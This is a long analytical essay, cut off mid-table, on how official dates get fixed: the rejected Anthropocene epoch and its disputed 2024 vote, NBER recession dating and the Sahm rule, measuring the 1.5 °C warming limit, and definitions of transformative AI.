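An observer in 1950 would have seen a five-year-old boom that followed a depression and a world war, with no evidence that it would continue. By then, people had released less than 70 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with about 470 billion today, according to the figures that Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues use. Anyone who announced a new epoch in 1950 would have been right by luck, and could not have pointed to the layer that the AWG later chose, because it had not formed yet.

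By 1975 the fallout marker was in the sediment, and carbon dioxide had risen since measurements began on Mauna Loa. Links' *Has the Anthropocene been canceled?* quotes Barbara Ward and René Dubos, who wrote in 1972 that a global crisis would take "decisive shape" within the lifetime of children already born. But this was a forecast, and the decline in fallout was evidence against it. Fallout had dropped steeply since the 1963 treaty, which showed that governments could stop one kind of global pollution within a few years. A careful observer in 1975 could have called the layer permanent while treating the state of the planet as an open question.

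The evidence in 2025 is different because much of the outcome no longer depends on what people decide next. In a model by Talento and Ganopolski that the AWG members cite, the next full ice age would have come about 90,000 years from now if people had emitted no carbon. With emissions of 500 billion tonnes, roughly the present total, it comes after about 200,000 years. In *Would Adding the Anthropocene to the Geologic Time Scale Matter?*, McCarthy, Head and colleagues expect the new state to last for tens of millennia. Turner and Waters call the planet's new course irreversible. People can't now make the climate change short-lived without taking carbon out of the air on an enormous scale, and they can't bring back extinct species.

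That answers much of Santana's argument, though it relies on models, and the size of the change depends on emissions. With low emissions, the climate of 2100 would be close to that of 3.1 million years ago, while with the highest, the climate of 2300 could be hotter than the early Eocene, some 50 million years ago. An observer in 2025 can therefore be fairly confident that the Holocene's stable climate will not return soon, but still have little idea how large a unit of geological time the change will justify.

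Declaring an epoch too early makes later corrections difficult. In 2015 many AWG members suggested starting the Anthropocene in 1945, with the first atomic explosion, and defining it by the date alone. If the ICS and IUGS had agreed that year, the ten-year rule would have barred changes to the date until 2025, although the AWG itself had moved to 1952 by 2023. It would be even more awkward if the epoch turned out to be a brief anomaly, because geologists would have to withdraw it, restore the Holocene and relabel whatever they had filed under the new name.

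Declaring the epoch too late does little harm to the geological time chart. Sediment laid down in 1952 will be as good a reference point in 2100 as it is now, so a committee that meets then can still put the boundary there. The economists who date recessions also accept a delay in exchange for a more reliable date. Waiting does hurt people alive in the meantime, who have to use a chart that describes their planet less and less well and deal with several rival meanings of "Anthropocene".

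A geologist who wants a time scale that will still be right in a thousand years therefore loses little by waiting. But Santana sets no limit on the wait and offers no test for when it should end. If the test were whether the planet will stay outside Holocene conditions for the next ten thousand years whatever people do, the AWG could argue that the evidence already meets it. If geologists had to see the new conditions stabilize first, no one alive today would live to vote on the question again.

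## Who decides: the 2024 vote and the dispute over procedure

In the winter of 2023–24, the 22 members of the SQS had to choose between declaring an epoch and waiting. The AWG had sent them a 191-page proposal on 31 October 2023. The vote was expected, since the subcommission had put it in its work plan for the year, according to the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). The members rejected the proposal by a ratio of three to one. The losing side said that the vote had broken the rules, and the dispute was still going on in October 2026.

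### The ballot

Zalasiewicz chaired the SQS and Martin Head was its second vice-chair. Because both belonged to the AWG, they left the running of the vote to Liping Zhou, the first vice-chair, and Adele Bertini, the secretary. The International Union of Geological Sciences described what followed in a statement on 20 March 2024. The ICS normally allows thirty days for discussion before a ballot, and the organisers expected to finish in late December. When Bertini moved to call the vote, Zalasiewicz and Head objected that members needed more time and had not seen all the relevant information. She and Zhou extended the discussion to the end of January, then opened the ballot on 4 February over renewed objections. It closed on 4 March.

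Twelve of the 22 members voted against the epoch and four voted for it. The IUGS counted three abstentions and three members who did not vote, but the internal ballot receipt, which Damianos quotes in *Anthropocene angst*, lists two abstentions. The receipt is the closest we have to an original record, so there were probably two abstentions and four members who did not vote. The proposal needed 60% and got 22% of the 18 votes, counting abstentions. If everyone who abstained or did not vote had voted yes, it would still have reached only 45%.

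The *New York Times* reported the result on 5 March, before the ICS or the IUGS had confirmed it. Members of the subcommission had told the newspaper, according to Brad Johnson's *Scientific Leaders* (2024), a post on the site Hill Heat. The next day Zalasiewicz and Head issued a press statement, which the environmental historian Jim Clifford reprinted. They called the vote "alleged", said that it violated the ICS statutes, and said that Zalasiewicz had asked for an inquiry and a procedure to annul it. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science and a member of the AWG, called the vote "a sham", according to Mapping Ignorance's *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* (2026). The IUGS upheld the vote two weeks later.

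### Time, terms and conflicts of interest

The complaint that members had too little time is weak. In *Response to Damianos*, Waters, Zalasiewicz, Head and three colleagues say the members voted after "minimal discussion of the scientific evidence". But Zhou and Bertini had allowed about a month more than they first planned, and the IUGS pointed out that the AWG had been publishing its case for years. Most voters must have known the main arguments long before the 191 pages arrived.

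Head had a better point when he told Eos that the AWG got no chance to revise its proposal after the discussion, although working groups customarily do. He said the voters therefore did not consider important new results. According to the IUGS, members saw no need for further samples from Crawford Lake because the evidence was already clear. That is a fair answer about plutonium, since more measurements would not have persuaded anyone who thought seventy years too short for an epoch. But it is a poor reason for not letting the AWG reply in writing to members' doubts about rank. Such a reply might have changed a few minds, but the AWG was seven votes short.

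Only the complaint about eligibility could have changed the result. Zalasiewicz and Head said that 11 of the 16 people who took part had served longer than the permitted twelve years. That would leave five valid votes, which they said was too few for a quorum. The published totals do not show how those five people voted, so the split could have been anything from 4–1 in favour to 5–0 against.

The IUGS replied that Zhou and Bertini had followed the statutes throughout and that the voters were scientists "of the highest calibre". Neither statement addresses the twelve-year limit on terms of office, which applies however expert the voters are. By the IUGS's account, though, the objections Zalasiewicz and Head raised before the ballot were about time and missing information, not terms of office. Zalasiewicz chaired the subcommission, and if most of its members had overstayed, they should have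 been replaced before the proposal arrived. Even if he and Head were right, the proper remedy would have been a new vote by a renewed subcommission, which the AWG would still have had to win.

Both camps also had officeholders who had campaigned on the question. Damianos writes that Zalasiewicz and Head were forbidden to vote because of a conflict of interest. They reply that they refused to vote because they considered the ballot illegitimate, and that the ICS statutes contain no rule on conflicts of interest. Gibbard had led the case for an event while he was secretary general of the ICS, and Walker had co-written that case. Both voted against the epoch. Finney had argued against the epoch since 2016. By 2024 he was secretary general of the IUGS, which approved the result on the authority of its president and secretary general (IUGS 2024).

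A court would not let people with such commitments judge the case, but their votes did not change the outcome here. If Gibbard and Walker had stood aside and Zalasiewicz and Head had voted yes, the proposed epoch would still have lost by ten votes to six. Their influence on other members is harder to measure. Waters and his co-authors suggest that members with little interest in the subject may have followed hostile officials in the ICS and IUGS, but they offer no direct evidence.

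The IUGS also relied on the endorsement of fifteen subcommission chairs. They are senior stratigraphers, but their endorsement was not an independent review because they belong to the organisation whose conduct was in question. It does suggest that the proposal would have struggled at the next stage. In All-geo's *Golden spike or no golden spike* (2024), a geologist who wanted his colleagues to say loudly that we live in the Anthropocene remarked that the 4–12 vote "is not exactly close", and that the proposal would have faced two more stages after the SQS.

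### The unpublished ethics report

Meanwhile, a geoethics commission was looking into how the stratigraphic bodies had handled the AWG. John Ludden, the president of the IUGS, already had its report when the SQS voted. Johnson writes that Zalasiewicz had asked for the members to see the report before voting, but that Zhou and Bertini went ahead without it. Ludden released it to the SQS and the AWG on 5 March, the day after the ballot closed.

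The report has never been made public, so outsiders rely on accounts from people who have read it. According to Zalasiewicz, the commission found that the AWG had been treated unfairly, with conflicts of interest, standards that did not apply to other working groups, and too little time for comment. Nobody had asked the AWG to respond to the discussion in the SQS, though doing so would have been normal. The commission called the whole process dysfunctional and recommended urgently suspending any voting, but it did not examine whether the voting was valid.

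On 1 October 2026 Georg Schäfer, Jürgen Renn, Christoph Rosol and Jochen Büttner revived the dispute with the paper *Science or strategy?* in the journal *Earth's Future*. According to Hayadan, which draws on James Dinneen's report in *Nature* the same day, Renn and his colleagues have read the ethics report and also say it advised suspending the vote immediately. They ask for the documents to be published and for an independent investigation. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, where Renn works, says on its page *2026 News from the MPI of Geoanthropology* that the paper documents "procedural flaws".

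The two descriptions of the ethics report agree, but both come from people close to the AWG. In *Evidence and experiment*, Rosol, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) report that two Berlin institutions had worked alongside the group since 2012. One was the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, and the other was the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, which later paid for the laboratory work. Schäfer also co-wrote the AWG leaders' response to Damianos. In a working paper, *The Decision for the Anthropocene*, Renn, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) call the decisive question "less stratigraphic than political". That view is respectable, but close to what Finney had long accused the epoch's supporters of believing.

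Finney told *Nature* that the responsible bodies had to make sure everyone followed the procedures, and that they had done so. In his view, the AWG failed to persuade the voters and concentrated on getting media attention for the word "Anthropocene". Bertini said she would accept an examination of the documents if it helped preserve the value of the scientific work behind the proposal. But she said there was also a technical explanation for the rejection, which she and a co-author had published in September 2026.

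Bertini's position is the more convincing of the two. Finney's assurance is hard to check while the ethics report stays private, and publishing it would place little burden on the IUGS. Readers could then see whether the commission advised a halt and what Ludden knew while the ballot was open. If, as Zalasiewicz says, the commission never examined whether the vote was valid, the report would probably not answer that question.

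### How the AWG built its case

The AWG began as a small group of geoscientists and grew to more than thirty members, including geographers, ecologists, archaeologists, lawyers and humanities scholars. According to the IUGS, by 2018 the ICS officers were worried that nine years of work had produced no proposal. They asked the group to concentrate on writing one, and agreed that only the group's geoscientists would vote on it. This restriction may explain why the AWG had 34 eligible voters in 2019 and only 23 in 2022.

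The Anthropocene Working Group both judged whether the epoch had merit and wrote the case for it. This is a less serious flaw than critics suggest, because the subcommission's role is to review the proposal sceptically. But a large majority within the working group is poor evidence of what geologists in general think, especially after dissenters leave.

Erle Ellis resigned from the AWG in 2023. *A Fond Farewell to the Anthropocene* (Ghosh, 2024) quotes his resignation letter, in which he accused the group of choosing to "systematically ignore overwhelming evidence" that people had been transforming the Earth for a long time. He thought this was bad science and bad for public understanding and action. "Ignore" is unfair, because the AWG had written at length about early human impacts and assigned them to the Holocene. Still, by the time the AWG finished its proposal, it had lost a member who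 would have argued within the group against an epoch beginning in the mid-twentieth century.

Damianos, a legal scholar at the University of Kent, observed the group for four years and thought it worked rather like a team of lawyers. The group had no money for its own fieldwork until the Berlin arts centre agreed to fund it in 2018, so its members spent much of the first nine years reading earlier successful proposals. They looked for precedents, such as the iridium layer at the end of the Cretaceous, and worded their own case to match. Damianos writes that the new epoch, even if "scientifically anomalous", might at least be "procedurally consistent".

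Waters and his co-authors answer that they used the standard methods because those methods apply to layers of any age. They are right that a working group should follow the rules, but doing so did not address the objection that voters described to Damianos in interviews. The voters said they had no particular quarrel with the plutonium data. They objected to ending the Holocene for a unit that might be shorter than the margin of error on the dates of older units. The AWG could use precedent to show that it had found a proper golden spike, but not to justify an epoch of seventy years.

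Damianos also argues that the group wanted to warn about the future in the language of geological fact, and that it used the press to pressure the committees. In *The anxious a priori* (2025) he links the effort to climate anxiety at a time when law and politics lag behind the science. His best material comes from a stratigraphy congress in Lille in July 2023, where AWG members went outside between sessions to talk to camera crews. Waters announced the choice of Crawford Lake at a hotel fifteen minutes' walk away, with a live stream to Berlin. At the closing ceremony the organiser showed a slide of a red MAGA cap, supposedly short for "Make the Anthropocene great again", next to a French proverb about putting the cart before the horse.

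The AWG's leaders give a different account of Lille. They say they had planned a press conference for April, but the ICS executive asked them to postpone it until the congress. The congress organisers then refused to host it, but the group's contract with its funder required an announcement. At the hotel, they said the choice was only one stage in the process. They also argue that naming a candidate early was not improper, because the proposals for dividing the Holocene were published in 2012, six years before ratification.

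This is a good answer to the charge of breaking procedure, and Damianos does not identify a rule that the AWG broke. The publicity may still have put pressure on the voters. A live-streamed announcement reaches people who will never read a discussion paper, and many of them could easily have thought that the epoch was already settled, so a committee that then voted no was bound to look as if it were taking something away.

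### What the headlines made of it

Hayadan separates three questions that much of the coverage treated as one: whether people are changing the Earth, whether the change merits a formal epoch, and whether the committees followed their rules. The SQS voted only on the second. The answers can come in almost any combination. Zalasiewicz says that the change is real, that it merits an epoch and that the vote was improper. Ellis accepts the change but opposes the epoch. Clifford is certain about the change and has no opinion on whether the geologists made the right decision.

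The *New York Times* ran one article under two headlines. A reader who saw only the online headline, "Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age? Nope, Scientists Say", could reasonably think that scientists had looked for a human transformation of the planet and not found one. The print headline, "Geologists Say It's Not Time to Declare a Human-Created Epoch", was accurate, as was *Smithsonian* magazine's "Scientists Reject Proposal to Define the Anthropocene".

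People with opposite politics made the same mistake of treating the vote as a judgment on the evidence of human impact. *Scientific Panel Concludes That the Earth Remains in the Holocene Epoch*, an article in the right-wing American magazine The New American, welcomed the vote as a sign that some science still resists blaming mankind for everything. *Despite Official Vote, the Evidence of the Anthropocene Is Clear*, an opinion piece carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, compared the decision with the attacks on Darwin and called it a "rejection of scientific evidence". A research network at the University of Vienna, in its *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, regretted that the leading geoscience bodies would "negate evidence" of human impact.

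In *The Anthropocene Event as a holistic framework for Earth Governance*, Koster (2025) blames leaders of the former AWG, among others, for this misreading. He has some grounds, because Waters told *New Scientist* before the vote that rejecting the epoch would be "almost akin to someone saying climate change doesn't exist". Damianos treats the remark as moral pressure on the voters. *Response to Damianos* restores the sentence before it, in which Waters said a rejection could make geologists appear to be overlooking human influence. In context, he was mainly predicting how the vote would look, and the American magazine's coverage showed that he was right. But his comparison with denying climate change also encouraged the confusion he was worried about.

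At least one voter may really have been confused on this point. Waters and his co-authors write that one SQS member who voted no does not accept that people are driving present climate change. The objections that the IUGS listed, by contrast, presuppose human impact and concern only its timing and the length of the proposed unit.

Oreskes argued that the irregularities "strongly suggest" that the SQS did not decide on scientific grounds. This does not follow, because a committee can neglect its membership rules and still have scientific reasons for its decision, and opponents of the epoch had been publishing theirs for years. Those reasons, however strong, do not excuse officials who let ineligible people vote, if that is what they did.

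### The word without the rank

The official chart has not changed. As the IUGS expected, people still use "Anthropocene" freely. Clifford wondered which word historians should use now that the geologists had "ruled out the Anthropocene", but the ICS has authority only over its own time scale. In a 2026 conference abstract, Koster and colleagues, including Gibbard, who voted no, praise "Anthropocene thinking" as a foundation for governing the Earth system. *We Are in the Anthropocene* (Rockström and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the present because global temperature has left its Holocene range.

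Others write as though the vote had approved the epoch. Tindall (2026), a senior editor at *PLOS One*, introduces the Anthropocene as "a geological epoch defined by human actions" in a post for the journal, *Environmental change in the Anthropocene*. The wording may be a slip, but the post appeared two and a half years after the ruling.

The AWG's supporters are more concerned that the word will lose its link to a date, so in September 2026 Zalasiewicz, Renn, the historian Julia Adeney Thomas and others proposed keeping 1952 as a common reference point. Their paper, *Future directions for Anthropocene research and its applications*, appeared in *Nature Reviews Earth & Environment*. According to iNews24, they argue that if the Anthropocene means any time when people have affected their environment, the word cannot show how the recent upheaval differs from what came before. They hope a shared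 definition will be useful in environmental policy, international law and teaching.

The journal published the proposal in a collection that also covers the opposing views. A university department, a museum or a treaty body could adopt 1952 as the start of the Anthropocene without asking the ICS, but they are not required to.

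## Official dates and early warnings: recessions and the 1.5 °C limit

Geologists rarely have to date a boundary while they are living through it, but economists do so with every recession, and climate scientists are now trying to do it for 1.5 °C of global warming, the limit governments set themselves in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In both fields, dates serve two conflicting purposes. Historians want a date for the record, which can come late but should never need changing. Governments that might send out money or build flood defences want a warning in time to act, even if some warnings turn out to be wrong.

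### How economists date a recession

No US law defines a recession, and the government has never compiled its own list of recession dates. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, published its first dates in 1929. In 1961 the Commerce Department began printing the NBER's dates in a monthly bulletin, without endorsing them. Since 1978 the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee, a small group of economists appointed by the bureau's president, has set the dates. Its first chair served for 46 years, almost four times as long as geologists may serve on a subcommission.

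The committee dates a recession from the month in which economic activity peaks to the month in which it reaches its trough. A recession therefore ends when the economy starts growing again, even if it is still weak. After the trough of June 2009, unemployment kept rising for four months, and the number of people on payrolls did not pass its old peak until May 2014.

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives three criteria for a recession: depth, diffusion and duration. Economic activity has to fall significantly, across most of the economy, for more than a few months. Each criterion must hold to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. In 2020 activity fell for only two months, normally too short to count, but NBER's dating committee called it a recession because the fall was so deep and widespread.

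Members look mainly at six monthly series: inflation-adjusted personal income excluding government transfers, payroll employment, employment as measured by a household survey, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. Income and payroll employment have carried the most weight in recent decades, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, but there are no fixed weights. This discretion was useful in 2020, when a fixed formula would have used misleading payroll figures. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020*, the payroll survey counted people on paid furlough as employed although they were producing nothing, so members also turned to the household survey, which left those people out. The drawback of discretion is that outsiders cannot calculate what the committee will decide.

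Newspapers often use a simpler definition of a recession, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). The committee rejects this definition because GDP is only one measure, two tiny declines would count, and the committee wants to name a month. The recession of 2001 did not include two consecutive quarters of decline. The date of a peak can also depend on whether it is measured in months or quarters. The monthly peak came in February 2020, but activity fell so steeply in March that it dragged down the whole first quarter, so the committee put the quarterly peak at the end of 2019.

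### Why the committee waits

Statistical agencies revise their early figures, sometimes by enough to move a peak or erase it. The committee also treats any recovery after it announces a peak as a new expansion, even one that starts the next day, so it has to be sure that a recession has happened before it makes the announcement.

In April 2010, NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee met to consider whether the recession was over. Most indicators had been improving for some time, but the committee decided that naming a date would be premature because many of the figures were still preliminary (*Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010*, 2010). It added that it acts only on actual indicators, not forecasts. Five months later it dated the trough to June 2009, ten months before the April meeting.

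The announcement lag, the time between a turning point and its official recognition, has varied a great deal since 2001:

| Turning point | Month | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 |
| Trough | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| Peak | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 |
| Trough | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| Peak | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 |
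| Trough | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The committee announces peaks an average of 8 months after they occur, and troughs almost 17 months after. It announced the 2001 recession in the recession's last month, and the 2020 recession two months after it had ended. Waiting this long has meant that the committee has not had to change any date since 1978. Geologists who wanted to put off a decision on the Anthropocene also hoped to avoid having to revise it later.

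The wait does little harm because hardly anyone acts on the announcement. Congress passed a stimulus law in February 2008, two months after the peak and almost ten months before the committee dated it. In April 2010 Frankel, a member of the committee, asked on his blog what importance investors, workers and consumers should attach to its latest statement, and answered, "Probably none."

### The Sahm rule

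In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a rule under which the government would send money to every adult as soon as unemployment had risen by a set amount. The payments would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year. A law passed in advance would settle the details, so that officials would not have to design a programme during a crisis.

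The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average from the previous twelve months. If the latest average is higher by 0.50 percentage points or more, the rule signals a recession. In April 2008, for example, the average was 5.0%, up from a low of 4.5% a year earlier, which was enough to signal a recession.

Averaging over three months keeps one odd month from triggering the payments. Sahm measured the rise from a recent low because the unemployment rate in a healthy economy drifts over the decades, so a fixed level such as 6% would mean different things at different times. She chose unemployment partly because each month's figure is published early the next month. The signal for April 2008 would have been available in early May, almost seven months before the committee's announcement. In 2001, the signal would have come nearly five months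 before the committee's announcement.

Unemployment is a proxy for recession, and the link between the two is based on past experience. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) points out that no theory explains why a half-point rise in unemployment should mean a recession. The pattern comes from a small number of American recessions and may not hold in future or in other countries. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the same formula identifies only 4 of 11 recessions in Japan.

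### The signal of 2024

In July 2024 American unemployment reached 4.3%, and the three-month average was 0.53 points above its low. By the Sahm rule, the United States was in a recession. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) read the signal that way, noting that the rule had made no mistakes between 1960 and 2022. On the day of the signal, however, Sahm herself told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that she was not worried that the economy was then in a recession.

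The Congressional Research Service listed the reasons for doubt a few weeks later. GDP had grown at rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters, and incomes were rising. Employers were still adding jobs, whereas employment usually falls within the first three months of a recession. About a third of the rise in unemployment came from people who had just entered or re-entered the labour force. The other two-thirds came from people who had lost jobs, mostly through temporary layoffs or the end of temporary work, so the economy had probably weakened somewhat.

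The Sahm rule's 2024 recession signal was a false alarm. The NBER still lists February 2020 as the latest peak. Since 1978 it has never taken more than twelve months to announce a peak, so it would almost certainly have announced one by now if a recession had begun in mid-2024. The Sahm indicator was back at zero by September 2026 (Sahm, *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*).

It may not have been the first. The Congressional Research Service counts a signal in November 1976 with no recession near it, and two more, in 1959 and 1969, that came shortly before a recession. Of these three, Sahm counts only the 1959 signal. Differences between the original and revised unemployment figures may explain the disagreement. If so, the results of even this simple rule depend on which version of the data is used.

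The economists Michaillat and Saez tried to make the rule faster without more false alarms. Unemployment and job vacancies both fluctuate randomly, but seldom at the same time. Their indicator uses whichever shows the smaller deterioration, so a blip in only one has no effect. Because this indicator is less noisy, they could lower the threshold. According to *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), this cut the average delay from 2.7 months to 1.2 and the longest from 7 months to 3. The estimated probability of a recession rises above zero when the indicator crosses a lower threshold and reaches 100% at an upper one. A government could start preparing payments at the lower threshold and send them at the upper one.

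The 2025 paper builds 95,832 indicators from the same two series and keeps only the rules that make no errors on past recessions. With so many candidates and so few recessions, some rules will have a perfect record by luck. This makes a perfect record weaker evidence that a rule is reliable, so the paper also tests how rules chosen on earlier data perform on later recessions.

### Ten years to confirm 1.5 °C

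The Paris Agreement sets its limit relative to pre-industrial temperatures, for which climate scientists use the average of 1850 to 1900. The limit refers to long-term warming, because single years vary naturally. During an El Niño, for instance, the tropical Pacific warms and temporarily raises the global temperature. But in late 2023, according to the University of Exeter, governments still had no formally agreed way to measure long-term warming.

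The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments governments accept as authoritative, averages temperatures over 20 years and treats the middle of the period as the year of crossing. If the planet warms at a steady rate, the 20-year average equals the temperature at the midpoint. Observations alone can confirm a crossing only ten years later, when the average is complete. On this measure, the planet passed 1.0 °C of warming in 2011, but nobody could confirm that until 2021.

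For the same reason, an average of past years understates how warm the planet is now. *Approaching 1.5°C* (Betts, Belcher and colleagues, 2024) gives average warming of 1.03 °C for the 20 years to 2022 and 1.15 °C for the last ten of them. The midpoints are five years apart, so the planet was warming by about 0.12 °C every five years. Adding five more years at that rate gives 1.27 °C for the end of 2022, almost a quarter of a degree above the 20-year average.

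In 2023, Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK Met Office and the University of Exeter, and his colleagues proposed in *Nature* to average the last ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten, so that the midpoint is the present. They wanted to identify a crossing of the 1.5 °C limit at once while still matching the IPCC's definition, so that a change of method would not shift the date. For 2022, this gave warming of 1.26 °C, with an uncertainty range of 1.13 to 1.43 °C.

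They tested several methods on past warming:

| Method | Year it gives for passing 1.0 °C | Earliest year it could show this |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 20 years | 2011 | 2021 |
| Average of the last 10 years | 2012 | 2017 |
| End of a 30-year straight-line trend | 2013 | 2013 |
| Ten years observed, ten forecast (World Meteorological Organization) | 2011 | 2011 |
| Ten years observed, ten projected (UK Climate Projections) | 2014 | 2014 |

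The trend line also has no delay, but Betts and colleagues reject it because the IPCC does not define future warming that way. Their own measure removes the delay but loses some precision. Its two versions in the table differ by three years because they use different forecasts for the second half of the period. The choice of emissions scenario matters much less. With the UK projections, the estimate for 2022 ranges only from 1.23 to 1.25 °C across three scenarios, because the scenarios diverge little in ten years.

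The NBER refuses to use forecasts, while the estimate that Betts and colleagues propose includes them, and both choices are reasonable. Forecasters of recessions have to predict a change of direction, which they do badly. Climate forecasters mostly have to extend a rise that greenhouse gases are already driving, although a large volcanic eruption could make their forecasts wrong for a few years. Each year an observation also replaces one of the forecasts in the estimate, so after ten years it has become an ordinary 20-year average that anyone can check.

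### Where warming stands in 2026

The world has passed 1.5 °C of warming on some measures but not on others, depending largely on how long a period they cover. The global temperature in November 2026 was 2.05 °C above the pre-industrial average, the first month on record above 2 °C, according to preliminary data in The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). The article attributes part of the heat to a very strong El Niño. The first year above 1.5 °C was 2024. The European climate service Copernicus is virtually certain that 2026 will be the second, and it expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5 °C too, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026).

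Long-term warming is still below the limit. PBS reported in September that some scientists put it at 1.4 °C on a 20-year average. That average is presumably centred on the present, as Betts and colleagues recommend, because an average of the past 20 years would be much lower.

A single year above 1.5 °C is an early but imprecise warning that long-term warming will reach that level. *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds* estimates that, under current policies, the first such year could come up to 12 years before long-term warming reaches 1.5 °C. After three such years, the chance that human-caused warming has reached 1.5 °C is at least 90%. If 2026 ends as Copernicus expects, there will have been two such years. According to Eos, two studies published in February 2025 concluded that the Earth had probably entered the 20-year period whose average warming will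 exceed the limit.

On 2 September 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the world would cross the 1.5 °C limit. Climate Centre's *UN urges faster action to set world on course* (2026) summarises UNEP's report, which finds that governments have not cut emissions fast enough to avoid the crossing and that warming will peak at about 1.8 °C even on optimistic assumptions. The report expects the crossing within the next few years. Betts and Debra Roberts were among its authors. Roberts told reporters that climate policy now had to deal with an overshoot, and that "none of our plans are prepared for that" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

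Betts warned in 2023 that relying on a 20-year average would cause a decade of preventable delay. He was right that it would delay confirmation, but governments did not need confirmation to prepare. Better temperature measurements would not have changed the message from UN officials, who, according to PBS, long maintained that the limit was still within reach after experts had said it was not.

### False alarms against delay

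With the same data and the same threshold, a longer average produces fewer false alarms and recognises a real crossing later. If the natural ups and downs of successive years were independent, averaging over N years would divide their typical size by the square root of N, while the delay would be N/2 years. Going from a 10-year to a 20-year average would then remove 29% of the remaining noise and double the delay, from five years to ten. (Real years are not quite independent, since one El Niño can affect two of them.)

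Raising a threshold also trades speed for certainty. A Sahm rule that required a rise of 0.6 percentage points would have given no signal in July 2024, but it would also have given none in April 2008, when the rise was exactly 0.50, until unemployment climbed further. Better information can reduce both false alarms and delays, as the vacancy figures did for recessions, but a choice between speed and certainty remains.

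The choice depends on how much harm each error would do. If Congress had adopted Sahm's payments by 2024, the false alarm would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments to households while the economy was growing. As a safeguard, Sahm had suggested that the signal trigger a vote in Congress instead of the payments themselves. Members could then have looked at the job and GDP figures and voted no, though in a real recession the vote would delay the payments by a few weeks.

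A premature warning about 1.5 °C would do much less harm, because the planet has already warmed by about 1.4 °C and is still warming, so preparations that start a few years early will be useful anyway. Waiting could do great harm. If long-term warming passes the limit in 2029, a 20-year average of observations will confirm it in 2039, and a city that had waited until then to plan its flood defences would already have needed them for years.

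## What "transformative AI" means and when it would count as arrived

People who try to date transformative AI don't agree on what it is, whereas economists who argue about the month a recession began roughly agree on what a recession is. Some define transformative AI by its effect on society and some by economic growth. Others define a level of ability, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), whatever its effects. A system could meet one of these definitions on the day its makers finish it and not meet another for decades, or ever.

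### Effect on society

The usual definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the industrial revolution or the agricultural one. The definition doesn't specify which abilities the AI must have, so a system that sped up one crucial science could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities.

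Since this left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology, and people later widely credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
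- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Testers could check the claim about jobs as soon as a system existed, even if no employer had bought it, but the claims about science and weapons depend on later history. "Transformative AI arrived in 2028" might be like "World War I began in 1914", a true sentence that nobody could have known was true at the time.

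In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. He adds in a footnote that Open Philanthropy's forecasts are for when an impact of that size is more or less locked in, which could be well before anyone feels it. Lock-in is harder to observe than the effects themselves, because it depends on what people could still prevent.

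*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides transformative AI into three levels. All three require change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. *Narrowly transformative* AI causes such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. *Transformative* AI causes it across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative* AI also changes the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

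Only radically transformative AI matches Karnofsky's meaning, so two people could agree that AI will matter about as much as electricity and still disagree about whether it is "transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by its *potential* for change. That lets them classify a system before its effects appear, but it also makes the classification hard to disprove if the effects never appear.

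### Economic growth

A growth threshold replaces some of this judgement with a number. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether information technology could make growth accelerate without limit, and counts this "singularity" as having arrived when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. At that rate the economy would double in under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

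His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like). The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace one with the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour continues to limit output, and better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production until output, *Y*, is nearly proportional to the amount of capital, *K*, multiplied by its quality.

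If the quality of capital improves at a rate *h* and people reinvest a share *s* of output, then output grows at a rate of *h* + *sY/K*, where *Y* is output and *K* is the capital stock. This growth rate keeps rising because each unit of capital produces more every year, so *Y/K* grows at the rate *h*. In Nordhaus's example, with *h* at 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years.

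He then looked for early signs of this in American data:

| If a singularity were near | What Nordhaus found |
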